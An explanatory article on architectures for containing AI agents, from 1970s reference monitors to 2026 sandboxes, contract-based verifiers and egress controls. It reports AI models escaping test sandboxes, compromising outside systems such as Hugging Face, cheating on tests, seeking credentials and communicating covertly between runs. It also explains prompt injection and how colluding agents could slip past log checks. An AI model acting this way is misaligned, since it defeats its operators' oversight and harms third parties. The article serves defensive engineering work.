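# Architectures for containing the actions of AI systems and how their requirements are verified

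## What it means to contain an AI system

Containing an AI system means limiting what it can reach or change in ways that do not depend on its good behaviour. Most of the ideas come from computer security, where engineers have worked since the early 1970s on how to run programs they have no reason to trust. These ideas became urgent for AI when companies began to connect language models to tools such as command lines, file systems and databases. A model with such tools is an agent, because its outputs become actions on computers or other systems. A containment architecture is the set of barriers, permissions and supporting services that together contain an agent. The boundary is the line between what the agent may affect and everything else.

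Other engineering fields have long relied on the same idea. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares it with the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails, and with the relief valve on a pressure vessel, which opens at a set pressure regardless of what caused the pressure to rise. Neither device depends on the rest of the plant working properly.

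### From a model's output to a file or a network

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Actions are carried out by the agent software, a conventional program around the model that engineers also call a harness, a scaffold or an agentic framework. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The agent software builds a prompt from the request, standing instructions, a note of the current folder and a list of available tools. One of these is a shell tool, which takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The model replies with structured text that names the shell tool and supplies the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file's contents. This text has no effect on the computer until the agent software parses it and starts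 a process to run the command. The software then adds the command's output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for one request, until the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call.

The path continues below the agent software. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020), a set of notes for students, explains that a process can do arithmetic in its own memory but needs a system call for anything more, such as opening a file or reaching the network. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The command above makes system calls to open and read the file. A command that uploaded the file would also make system calls to create a network connection and write data to it, and the kernel would pass the data to the network card.

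Engineers can put a check at each hand-over on this path. The checks they built for older programs also work on agents, because agents "still read files, open sockets, and spawn processes", as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* puts it.

A sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent's code runs with restricted access, may cover only some of the agent's actions. The Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Bolin notes that tools from outside servers, which users attach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard, have to enforce their own limits. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap in the agent system IronClaw, which runs a tool in a restricted environment if the agent calls it directly but not if the call goes through an MCP server. Another system, NemoClaw, launches the whole agent inside one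 sandbox, which removes most of this problem.

Putting everything inside the sandbox is risky because the agent software often holds passwords and access tokens. Anthropic first built its hosted agent service this way, so code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials, and an attacker could obtain them by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company moved the agent software out and made the tokens unreachable from the sandbox. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also keeps Inspect, its framework for testing models, outside the sandbox and has it send commands in. Inspect must still read whatever comes back, and UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might one day attack Inspect's own code through that route.

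### How containment differs from training and monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out three safeguards: monitoring, which detects worrying behaviour so that people can respond; alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely; and security measures, which limit what an AI system can access or affect. Containment belongs with the security measures because it restricts which actions are possible. Training may make a model less likely to delete a database, but the model can still delete it. Monitoring may detect the attempt, but possibly too late to prevent it. If the model's database account is read-only, the deletion fails even if the attempt goes undetected.

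Training and monitoring can work well and still let some failures through. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in a model's input, attackers had a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% on single attempts, and around 5–6% when they had 100 tries and could adapt. An automatic reviewer of Anthropic's coding agent catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they execute. An attacker who can retry will eventually succeed, and an agent that acts all day will eventually take an overeager action that the reviewer misses.

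Moon and Varshney go further, concluding that no method that acts on the model can show that a system is unable to do something, because every such method depends on some property of learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify. But they also place ordinary sandboxing in the weakest class of assurance, alongside adversarial testing of the model, because engineers have audited sandboxes but not proved them correct. Moving the safeguard from the model to its surroundings therefore replaces a dependence on learned behaviour with a dependence on conventional software, which can still fail but which people can read, test and sometimes prove things about.

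Containment also cannot prevent some kinds of harm. An agent can give false or manipulative advice even if its boundary has no flaws, and Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from what their method can guarantee. A boundary also doesn't protect what is inside it, so an agent with permission to edit a folder can ruin the folder. But a boundary can limit the damage from a failure, which security engineers call the blast radius. Anthropic argues for containment because better training has steadily made failures less likely, while the damage that one failure could do keeps growing as agents get more access.

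### What the boundary has to withstand

A threat model states what the containment must withstand and from whom. For agents, Anthropic groups the risks under three sources.

Users can misuse an agent through malice or carelessness. They may direct it to cause harm, bypass a check they find annoying, or run a destructive command they do not understand.

The model itself can misbehave, which here means taking a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. A more capable model misreads fewer situations, but it is also better at finding methods that nobody thought to forbid.

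Outsiders can attack through whatever the agent reads or connects to. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Outsiders can also use conventional attacks against the agent software and its network services.

It is often hard to tell from a single action whether the cause is a careless user, a model taking an unexpected approach or a hostile web page. Containment works without identifying the cause. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there.

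A threat model must also state what the designers have chosen to rely on. *Sandlock* (2026), for example, describes a sandbox for agents on ordinary Linux machines. It assumes that an attacker may influence the code in the sandbox, including downloaded packages and commands that the model generates. Its trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for the containment to hold, consists of the kernel, the program that supervises the sandbox and the agent software that embeds it. It excludes kernel flaws, attackers who already have administrator rights on the machine, and side channels, which are leaks through incidental effects such as timing. Designers commonly leave out kernel flaws, but this is a large exclusion. Moon and Varshney point to Copy Fail, a recently disclosed flaw that gave ordinary programs elevated privileges and had been in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade.

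### The layers, from the inside out

The agent software is the innermost layer. It determines which tools the model can call, which of them need a person's approval and, as the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) puts it, how much of the environment to expose to each action. Its strength is that it handles each action as a call to a specific tool with specific arguments. But once a shell command has started a program, the agent software has little information beyond the command's text about what the program does.

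A process sandbox on Linux usually combines several kernel features, which the technology news site The Stack described in August 2026. Namespaces hide other processes, file systems and networks from the program. Control groups limit its use of processor time and memory. A filter called seccomp blocks selected system calls. Engineers call a package of such restrictions around a program a container. Each feature has gaps that the others must cover. For instance, Krzyzanowski explains that a seccomp filter cannot compare strings, because it can read the numbers in a system call but cannot follow a reference to text. It can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but it cannot allow one file name and refuse another.

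All containers on a machine share its kernel, and a single flaw in that kernel is enough for an escape. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which sets out a design for agents in large container systems, therefore calls for stronger isolation wherever agents run code they have generated. One option is gVisor, a tool from Google that places a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the machine's kernel. This reduces the number of requests that reach the machine's kernel but slows programs that make many system calls. The other option is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Code that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine must still defeat the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, before it can reach the host. Stripped-down virtual machines called microVMs start quickly enough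 to give every task its own.

Isolating an agent from its host does not restrict where data can go. An agent in a well-built virtual machine with an open internet connection may be unable to harm its host but still able to send a confidential file to a stranger. Network controls restrict egress, the traffic leaving the contained environment, typically by blocking every destination that is not on a list of permitted ones, called an allowlist. Cutting the connection altogether would be simpler, but coding agents have legitimate reasons to reach model providers, package libraries and documentation sites. UK AISI therefore uses separate scales for host isolation, network isolation and tool restrictions, and an evaluation can need a high setting on one and a low setting on another.

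The software barriers in a containment system depend on checks made by the hardware beneath them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains these checks using a simple machine. A register in the processor holds the lowest memory address that the current program may use and the count of locations beyond it. Extra circuitry compares every memory reference with that range. Another bit records whether the processor is in its privileged state, the only state in which a program can change the register. An ordinary program can switch the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, hands control to the supervisor (the forerunner of today's kernel) at a fixed entry point. Modern processors use more elaborate versions of these checks.

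Defence in depth means using several independent barriers, so that containment should survive the failure of any one. The hard part is making the barriers independent. For example, the same kernel enforces both namespaces and seccomp filters, so a flaw in that kernel may defeat both.

### Origins in the 1970s

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its defences kept outsiders away from the machine but could not stop a legitimate user who wrote hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's solution, the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list amounts to a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write"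 in the cells.

The mechanism that does the checking must meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the checks can switch them off.
- The system must always invoke it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this complete mediation, and for an agent it means that every outside effect passes through the boundary's checks.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can establish that it meets the other two.

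Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting for a user, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would meet that requirement, but its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and teams that tried to break in had succeeded several times. Anyone who now counts a full Linux kernel as part of an agent's trusted base faces the same trade-off.

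A year later, *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described a problem that access checks don't solve. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Access rules can't block the program from reading the data, because it needs the data to do its work. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups: storage that an outsider can read later; legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, where the program could encode a few bits in the amount; and covert channels, which were not intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the machine's speed.

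A program cannot leak data if it keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program, but Lampson thought this rule quite impractical. He proposed instead that a confined program may call other programs only if they are trustworthy or also confined. The same rule applies to tools that run outside an AI agent's sandbox, so the agent is not fully confined unless there are grounds to trust those tools. Lampson also doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel through which data could leak in a system of even moderate complexity, and he accepted that some customers would settle for a limit on the rate of leakage.

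Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from the experience of the period. The most influential has been least privilege, which holds that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs that need auditing afterward. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, bases access on permission instead of exclusion, as an allowlist does. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, so a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

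This work concerned programs written by people. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considered AI systems that might tamper with their own tests, and identified requirements for a container in which to test them.

### Requirements, construction and evidence

Containing an AI system involves choosing a requirement, building something that enforces it, and gathering evidence that it holds. A requirement is a statement precise enough to check, such as a rule that an agent may change files only inside one project folder. A sandbox profile could enforce this rule, as could a virtual machine to which the host exposes only that folder. Evidence that the rule holds might come from a mathematical proof about the code, attempts to break out, or expert review. Designers get into trouble when they merge these three tasks, because engineers can flawlessly implement a badly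 chosen requirement, and a sound design can contain a programming error that no test has exercised.

Anderson's method was to first state the threats, then define a model of a system that would withstand them, turn the model into a design, and implement it. Certification required proving that the model was secure and separately showing that the real system corresponded to it.

Evidence is the hardest of the three to supply, because containment is a negative requirement. One can show that an agent can do its job by watching it work, but Saltzer and Schroeder observed that showing it cannot reach anything forbidden requires demonstrating that the designers have anticipated every possible threat. Break-in attempts can reveal flaws, but Anderson wrote that when a team tries and fails, one can say only that the security state of the system is unknown.

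## How containment requirements are written down

### From a wish to a requirement

"The agent must not leak data" is too vague to check. To turn it into a requirement, an engineer has to specify which data to protect, a threat model that includes who might try to extract them, the boundary that separates inside from outside, the property that must hold at that boundary, and how to tell whether it holds, including what observation would count as a leak.

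*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) works through most of this for a sandbox that runs coding agents in a microVM on Apple computers. Its threat model treats the agent itself as the adversary, with full privileges inside the sandbox. Prasakis separates two boundaries because they protect different assets. The "south" boundary, between the sandbox and the user's computer, protects the computer's running programs and every file that the user has not shared with the sandbox. The "north" boundary, to which the wish about leaking belongs, lies between the sandbox and all other machines, including the internet. It protects the files that the user has shared, and it protects outsiders from attacks that the agent might launch.

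Choosing the property to require is difficult because a rule can be precise and easy to check yet still allow a leak. In Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, Anthropic allowed traffic only to approved destinations, which a program can check for every connection. Data leaked while the rule held. The allowlist included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run, and the files ended up in an outsider's account on that service. The rule restricted where data went but not whose account received it. Anthropic changed the rule so that requests to the service must also carry the credential issued to that particular session. It now regards an allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address.

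The last ingredient is a way to tell whether the property holds. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) offers a template: system *U* has property *P* over the completed tests *C*, with uncertainty *Q*, in sandbox *S*, under assumptions *Λ*, with interventions *I* and measurement procedure *M*. A wider claim *D* about deployment follows only as far as *Λ* justifies it. For the leaking agent, *P* might be that none of 500 attempts to reach an unlisted address succeeded, and *D* that the agent will not leak customer files in deployment. Inferring *D* from *P* requires assuming that the attempts covered the routes a real attacker would use, that the monitors could detect all the traffic, and that the deployed configuration matches the tested one. Writing these assumptions down gives critics specific claims to challenge.

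Singh and colleagues also describe each threat in six fields: the actor, the path, the boundary it crosses, the component it targets, the consequence, and a record of the control that should stop it. The record must include evidence that the control worked and the risk that remains. For a firewall rule, a reviewer needs the configuration and the activation log from the run under review, not just a design document that lists the rule.

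Some requirements are stricter still. Moon and Varshney state theirs as mathematical predicates and prove them for every action the AI could emit. Most designers work less formally, and they have no finished official list to copy from. The US standards agency is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions planned for single agents and for groups of agents. By October 2026, however, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* had yielded only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI: a September 2026 executive order made federal agencies switch terms.)

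### The first list for AI

The first systematic requirements for AI, in *The AGI Containment Problem*, were for a system that did not yet exist. This was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do most cognitive tasks about as well as a person, which its makers would need to test before they could trust it. James Babcock's slides on the paper define a container as a computing environment that enforces invariants, meaning conditions that must always hold:

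- The container runs only the code its operators want, in the places they want. An AI may get code to run without permission, for instance if the program that displays its output has a flaw.
- It has no unexpected input or output channels. Like Lampson's covert channels, these include physical effects such as timing and radio interference.
- Log files and debugging information are accurate.
- Tripwires, which shut the AI down at signs of trouble, are reliable.
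- Execution is reproducible, which means keeping track of inputs, random seeds and software versions.
- Resets are secure, so that nothing survives one, even inside a disk controller or a graphics card.
- Tests are isolated from one another.

Only the first two requirements are mainly about keeping the AI in. The rest let experimenters trust their results. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) argue that this matters because an unsafe AGI would probably try to falsify its tests to look safe. For the same reason, they reject the obvious solution of disconnecting the computer from every network, which does nothing to protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from tampering.

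In their guidelines, Babcock and colleagues sort the available mechanisms into five categories: physical isolation, programming languages that prevent unsafe operations, process sandboxes, virtual machines, and emulators that imitate a processor one instruction at a time. Mechanisms in the same category tend to have similar limitations, so they advise combining mechanisms from different categories. The layers should be arranged so that an AI can attack an outer one only after it has broken all the inner ones, and intrusion detection should catch it while it is still working through them.

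A search of a public vulnerability database found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product examined had had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years. Graphics processors, on which most machine learning runs, were a particular worry because their drivers are very complicated and need low-level access to the hardware. None of the tools was built for a cluster of connected machines, where an AGI would probably run. The AI might also persuade someone to let it out.

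How much of this to adopt depends on what researchers will put up with. The guidelines distinguish three levels:

- Light containment has to be convenient, and uses ordinary firewalls, sandboxes and virtual machines.
- Medium containment may add modest costs, such as specialised hardware or stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.
- Heavy containment needs strong theoretical grounds for believing that nothing can get around it. One example is to allow the AI only a few yes/no answers, so that it has no room to manipulate anyone.

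Babcock and colleagues expected competition to rule out heavy containment in practice. They also warned that if a container hindered research, a researcher would eventually break something critical to security to get around it.

The 2016 list only partly supplies the ingredients above. It has a preliminary threat model and seven properties, but no procedure for checking most of them. "No unexpected channels" is a negative requirement, the kind Saltzer and Schroeder found hard to demonstrate. The guidelines mostly rely on time and careful review by many independent experts to check the properties.

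### How the assumptions look in 2026

The slides assumed that future AIs might be able to discover new security vulnerabilities, and this has happened. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 used previously unknown flaws to get past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Runs that should have been separate had also been exchanging messages through shared infrastructure. Test isolation and the ban on unexpected channels, both on the 2016 list, had failed. OpenAI is now building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access further.

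The predictions about motives were less consistently accurate. The 2017 threat model relied on a theory that almost any advanced AI would seek self-preservation, self-improvement and more resources. The slides added the aim of scoring well on tests, which fits the July incident best, because OpenAI names attempts to cheat on the tasks by finding solutions online as a primary driver. The agents also sought credentials and access, sometimes for the benefit of other agents, which gives the 2017 theory some support. But container designers in 2026 have good reason to worry about a model that is only trying too hard to pass a test.

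The guidelines expected only a very small number of people to deal with the AI directly, after screening and training. That assumption has failed, because agents now work for software developers and office staff. Anthropic says it can't expect a typical Cowork user to judge a shell command, and even the developers who use its coding agent approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw. In an informal survey of 68 coding agent users, recruited through personal and university networks, Prasakis found that fewer than 40% run their agents in a sandbox. The sample was small, but the result fits the 2017 warning about inconvenient containers.

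The guidelines also assumed that researchers would control everything the AI learns, and suggested keeping books on psychology and computer security away from it. Developers now train language models on huge collections of public text that contain plenty about both subjects, then let agents read web pages and documents that nobody has vetted, which makes prompt injection possible. The 2017 threat model barely covers prompt injection and treats outsiders mainly as spies who might undermine the container.

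The guidelines separate technical tripwires, which respond to events such as self-modification, from semantic tripwires, which respond to the content of the AI's thoughts or plans. In 2017 it seemed too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew what algorithms an AGI would use. That limitation has eased because today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, and OpenAI runs monitors that read it. These monitors are recognisably semantic tripwires, although agents were active in OpenAI's systems for weeks before the company understood what was happening.

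Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a temporary tool for testing an AGI until it had safer motives. Containment has since become a permanent part of products that do routine work, which raises the problem of what an agent may decide while it stays inside its boundary, a problem the 2016 list did not cover.

### Limiting what an agent may decide

*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) proposes four layers of security for systems in which several agents share a business task. The infrastructure layer identifies each agent and keeps tamper-resistant logs. The role-structural layer limits the decisions and actions open to each agent. The resource-access layer uses sandboxes and policy checks to limit what an agent can reach. The semantic layer uses classifiers and other safeguards around the model to judge the meaning of its inputs and outputs.

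Most containment methods that engineers use today belong to the resource-access layer, where the principle is least privilege. ElBendary works on the role-structural layer and governs it by "least agency", which means limiting what an agent may decide and specifying who must verify a decision, and how, before anyone commits to it. A system can satisfy one principle and ignore the other. Suppose an agent is allowed to read job applications and write "advance" or "reject" in a database. Those may be the fewest permissions the job requires, but the agent could still reject people for their age, because the same write permission covers fair and unfair rejections.

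Others share this idea. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) note in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, had already discussed "excessive agency". The identity-software company Auth0 sums up the list as a move from least privilege to least agency.

ElBendary divides each operation into three roles. A precondition verifier checks the inputs and the starting conditions. An actor does the work. A postcondition verifier checks the result and calls in a human if necessary. An orchestrator coordinates them, but it counts as an actor, so it may not verify its own actions.

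The roles follow a cycle ElBendary calls Propose-Verify-Act-Verify. The actor proposes a plan, and a verifier checks it against the preconditions. If the plan passes, the actor carries it out while the system records what happens. A verifier then checks the output against the postconditions and compares the plan with the record. Any deviation goes to a human. ElBendary adapted the cycle from how organisations control clerical work, where someone checks that a case is ready, does the task, validates the result and closes the file.

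### From a business process to a contract

ElBendary writes the requirements that the verifiers check as contracts, following Design by Contract, a method that Bertrand Meyer described for ordinary software in 1992. A precondition must be true before a component runs, a postcondition is what the component guarantees afterwards, and an invariant stays true throughout. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that engineers can reason about a chain of components this way, because one component's postcondition can supply the next one's precondition. The same paper warns that the method does not transfer directly to agents, because people instruct them in prose and the same instruction can produce different behaviour on different runs. Its framework therefore uses a probabilistic standard for meeting a contract. ElBendary still requires certainty, but only for conditions that an ordinary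 program can check.

Turning an office procedure into a contract takes nine steps. Analysts first choose a process with clear limits, state the benefits they expect and confirm that they can observe the necessary data while the process runs. They then describe the process in a use case, a standard document in software analysis that sets out the participants, their goals, the normal course of events and what happens on each path where something goes wrong. Next they mark the points that call for interpretation or judgement, which are the only ones that need an AI, and break these into small operations that someone can verify separately.

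Each operation has a contract that lists its required and optional inputs, preconditions, postconditions, invariants, failure conditions, and when it must stop, undo its work or call a human. The analysts must express every condition in terms that a program can observe and compute from the system's state. They then label each condition as structural, such as "The score is a number from 0 to 100", or semantic, such as "The summary is fair to the candidate". Classifiers check the semantic conditions. Finally, the analysts check that the contracts cover every path in the use case and do not conflict.

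ElBendary argues that this adds little work, because any well-run software project already produces such descriptions. That seems optimistic, since use cases are usually written for people, who fill gaps with common sense. ElBendary also concedes that much of the relevant knowledge is tacit and that errors in the rules will spread through the system. A language model may draft the contracts, but a conventional program must validate the drafts and a human must approve them.

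*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a similar contract with five parts: context and preconditions, permitted inputs, acceptable outcomes, a procedure for reaching a verdict, and limits on behaviour. The contract accepts a class of outcomes, including declining to answer and escalating, because an agent can do a task properly in many ways. Because the verdict procedure is part of the contract, anyone who writes a condition must also specify how to judge it.

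### The six constraints

A design complies with ElBendary's architecture only if it satisfies six constraints at once.

*Separation of responsibility* keeps actors and verifiers apart. Each contract has its own verifier, which identifies it by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contract's text. The verifier receives the contract as an input each time, and any mismatch between the text and the hash goes straight to a human as a possible attack. Operators must also be able to trace each verifier's deployment to a person or legal entity, so that someone is accountable.

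*Pre-deployment coherence checking* tests the whole set of contracts for contradictions and gaps, and a human has to approve the set. Some conflicts depend on the system's state, so another check runs during operation.

*Value stream binding* ties every operation to the value stream it serves, which is a business process from start to finish, such as screening applicants. Every action includes the unique identifier and timestamp of the run it belongs to. If an operation has to behave differently in two processes, it needs two contracts. This is meant to stop an agent from repeating behavior that is acceptable in one process in another where nobody approved it.

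*Temporal isolation* limits each run to a single pass through the process. When the run ends, the agents lose their working memory and return to the last state known to be sound.

*Strict knowledge verification before accumulation* governs what agents may store in long-term memory. After a run, an actor can submit an account of the steps it followed, which is stored only if the verifier finds that it matches the logs.

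*Deterministic verification* requires conventional programs, with no language model in them, to do all the structural checks: fingerprints, formats, identifiers, resets and escalation triggers. A language model acting as verifier might be persuaded to accept a false contract, whereas a program that compares two fingerprints gives the same answer however persuasive the text is.

### Screening a résumé

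ElBendary's case study applies all this to the screening of job applicants. One run covers one candidate for one job. The inputs are the résumé, the job description and the employer's screening policies, and the run ends with a decision to advance the candidate, reject them or refer the case to a human. The five operations are parsing the résumé, extracting the criteria, evaluating the candidate, checking compliance with policy, and forming the decision.

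The contract for the evaluation step allows the actor to score only permitted features, such as skills, experience and certifications, and forbids the use of protected attributes. Suppose a résumé contains a hidden instruction to ignore the criteria. The actor proposes how it will evaluate the candidate, and the verifier checks the proposal against the preconditions. The actor then produces a score, and the verifier checks that the output has the required format, that the score uses only permitted features, and that the logged steps match the plan. If the instruction has made the model violate the contract in any of these ways, the case goes to a human. If every check passes, the decision goes ahead, and the log keeps the contract references, steps and check results for later audit. The system then resets the agents' working memory before the next candidate, so a poisoned résumé cannot influence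 the next evaluation through that memory.

The structural checks miss some problems. If the wording of a résumé leads the model to overrate the candidate's experience, the score still passes because it is well-formed and based on a permitted feature. The checks also miss bias through proxies, where a harmless-looking feature stands in for a protected one. ElBendary assigns this problem to the semantic layer. To check features, a program can read the ones the actor lists in its output, but ElBendary does not explain how it would establish which ones affected the language model's score.

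### How much the propositions establish

ElBendary supports the architecture with seven propositions, each linking some of the constraints to a type of attack. The propositions are reasoned arguments, and ElBendary says they are not formal proofs. There is no prototype, so the résumé case is a walk-through on paper.

A verifier compares fingerprints to detect whether an attacker has replaced the approved contract *c* with another contract *c′*. If the hash function *h* is sound, the attacker cannot find a different contract with the same fingerprint, so *h(c′)* ≠ *h(c)* and the verifier raises an alarm. This argument is convincing as long as nobody can alter the verifier or the fingerprint stored in it, which is Anderson's earlier requirement that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof.

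The argument about collusion is weaker. ElBendary reasons that if two agents communicate outside their approved operations, the log will have no entry for the exchange, and the verifier will notice this when it compares the agents' accounts with the log. But if an agent also leaves the exchange out of its account, the account will match the log and the comparison won't reveal the exchange. The separate runs that communicated through OpenAI's shared infrastructure suggest that this case is plausible.

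Another proposition is that no loophole the coherence check can detect reaches deployment. This is true almost by definition, so the protection it offers depends on how much the check can detect. ElBendary leaves the method of checking to future research.

ElBendary does not guarantee that the semantic layer, which checks meaning, will catch enough attacks. The risk of missing an attack from the system's operating environment depends entirely on how good this layer is, and structural checks cannot bring that risk down to a level the organisation will accept if the layer is weak. The paper's openness about this limit is a strength, but its approach leaves the hardest part of the job to classifiers, which, like the automatic reviewer of Anthropic's coding agent, miss some of what they should catch. ElBendary also admits that the separation can fail, since malicious text might lead an actor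 to produce output that passes the format check and exploits a gap in it.

### What the two sets of requirements share

The 2016–17 container is for testing a possibly hostile AI and the 2026 contracts are for running an office process, but the two overlap a good deal.

| Subject | Container for testing (2016–17) | Contracts for agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Must be accurate | Assumed to resist tampering |
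| Reset between runs | Must leave nothing behind, even in hardware | Required, but assumed to work correctly |
| Checks on the AI | Tripwires out of the AI's reach | Verifiers separate from actors |
| Judging meaning | Semantic tripwires, left for later | Classifiers, with no guarantee |
| Unexpected channels | Forbidden | Only as far as the logs reveal them |
| Manipulation of staff | A central concern | Not addressed |
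| Which decisions an agent may make | Not addressed | Set by a contract for each operation |
| Conflicts between requirements | Not addressed | Checked before deployment |

The first two rows matter most. The earlier work requires accurate logs and a secure reset, and ElBendary assumes both. The paper acknowledges that several of its seven propositions fail if an agent can edit the log. The contracts therefore depend on the older kind of containment and cannot replace it. An agent that can break out of its sandbox can probably also reach the records that its verifiers rely on.

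*ContractWarden* (2026) implements contracts at that lower level. A person authorises a contract that covers the assets involved in a task. The system loads it into the operating system's kernel before the task's program starts, and the kernel then blocks the file and network operations that the contract prohibits. The kernel therefore enforces the written requirement from outside the agent, which ElBendary's design does not yet do in practice. But the kernel handles files and connections, so it cannot check whether a rejection is fair.

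## Which requirements matter most to safety

### What published sources put first

Most writers on agent security single out a few requirements that other protections depend on, rather than ranking them all. Their choice tends to reflect what they have had to contain.

The most important requirement is that something other than the agent enforces its isolation. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, treats an agent as an insider, whatever its motives, because it can read secrets and change code and has the skill to use both (CoSAI, 2026). The same precautions should cover an agent that an attacker has hijacked and one that works around a security control only to finish its task. The chipmaker NVIDIA recommends enforcing isolation in the operating system, since coding agents run arbitrary code by design.

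Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent helps engineers keep cloud services running. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the trade-off Microsoft faced between safety and autonomy. Human review makes the agent safer but less autonomous, while standing credentials, which stay valid between tasks, preserve its autonomy but raise the risk. Microsoft compromised by moving control out of the model and into the software environment around it.

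After its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI gave the most weight to independent layers. Its technical report on the incident, released in August, identifies several requirements that the environment did not meet. CoSAI also recommends most of them.

| Requirement | What was wrong in July, according to OpenAI | What CoSAI recommends |
|---|---|---|
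| Complete mediation | Not discussed under that name | A check on every action, outside the agent's reach |
| Control of egress | Shared services gave agents an indirect route to the internet | Treat every permitted channel as a possible leak |
| No power over one's own boundary | Workloads and compromised services could change their network boundary | Alerts on any attempt to alter the sandbox |
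| Independent layers | Isolation needed strengthening at several layers | Several layers, with stronger isolation where a shared kernel is not enough |
| Limited credentials and authority | Many workloads shared one credential | Short-lived credentials, and authority tied to a particular resource |
| Separation of agents | Separate runs communicated through a shared server | No separate recommendation |
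| Fast stopping | Responders needed a quicker way to halt evaluations | Automatic suspension when access looks abnormal |

### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and entered the systems of three organisations. The environment did not meet the requirement to control egress. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this failure to a misconfiguration. CoSAI recommends that, before any run, a program confirm that the sandbox blocks what its policy forbids. This check might have caught the misconfiguration.

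UK AISI's case was different because the institute had opened the connection on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to learn what they can do. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. The missing requirement was a limit on what agents could do once they were online. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what was off limits, although an instruction alone would not have contained them.

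Less is public about the remaining cases. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. CoSAI reports that Kimi K3, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot, left a test sandbox in August to fetch the answers. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written blog post summarising press coverage, describes a Google model that entered three outside systems in May. These brief accounts show little more than that the models could reach things outside their tests.

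### Every action and every way out

Complete mediation is nearly a precondition for the other requirements. A rule about files or networks can't stop an action that never reaches the program that applies the rule. CoSAI therefore asks for a binding check on every tool call, file access, network request and new process.

In a test that CoSAI describes, researchers put nine leading models in a sandbox that combined several Linux restrictions. The sandbox's system-call filter did not cover one class of calls, and models found this gap without prompting. The Linux kernel documentation had warned about this mistake for a decade. Newer models tried more of the standard attacks but did not find the gap. CoSAI thinks safety training may explain the difference, but advises against relying on such restraint because further training can remove it.

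Approvals can leave a similar gap. If a user approves a command once and the agent software then lets the agent run it any number of times, nobody checks the later runs. NVIDIA considers this inadequate.

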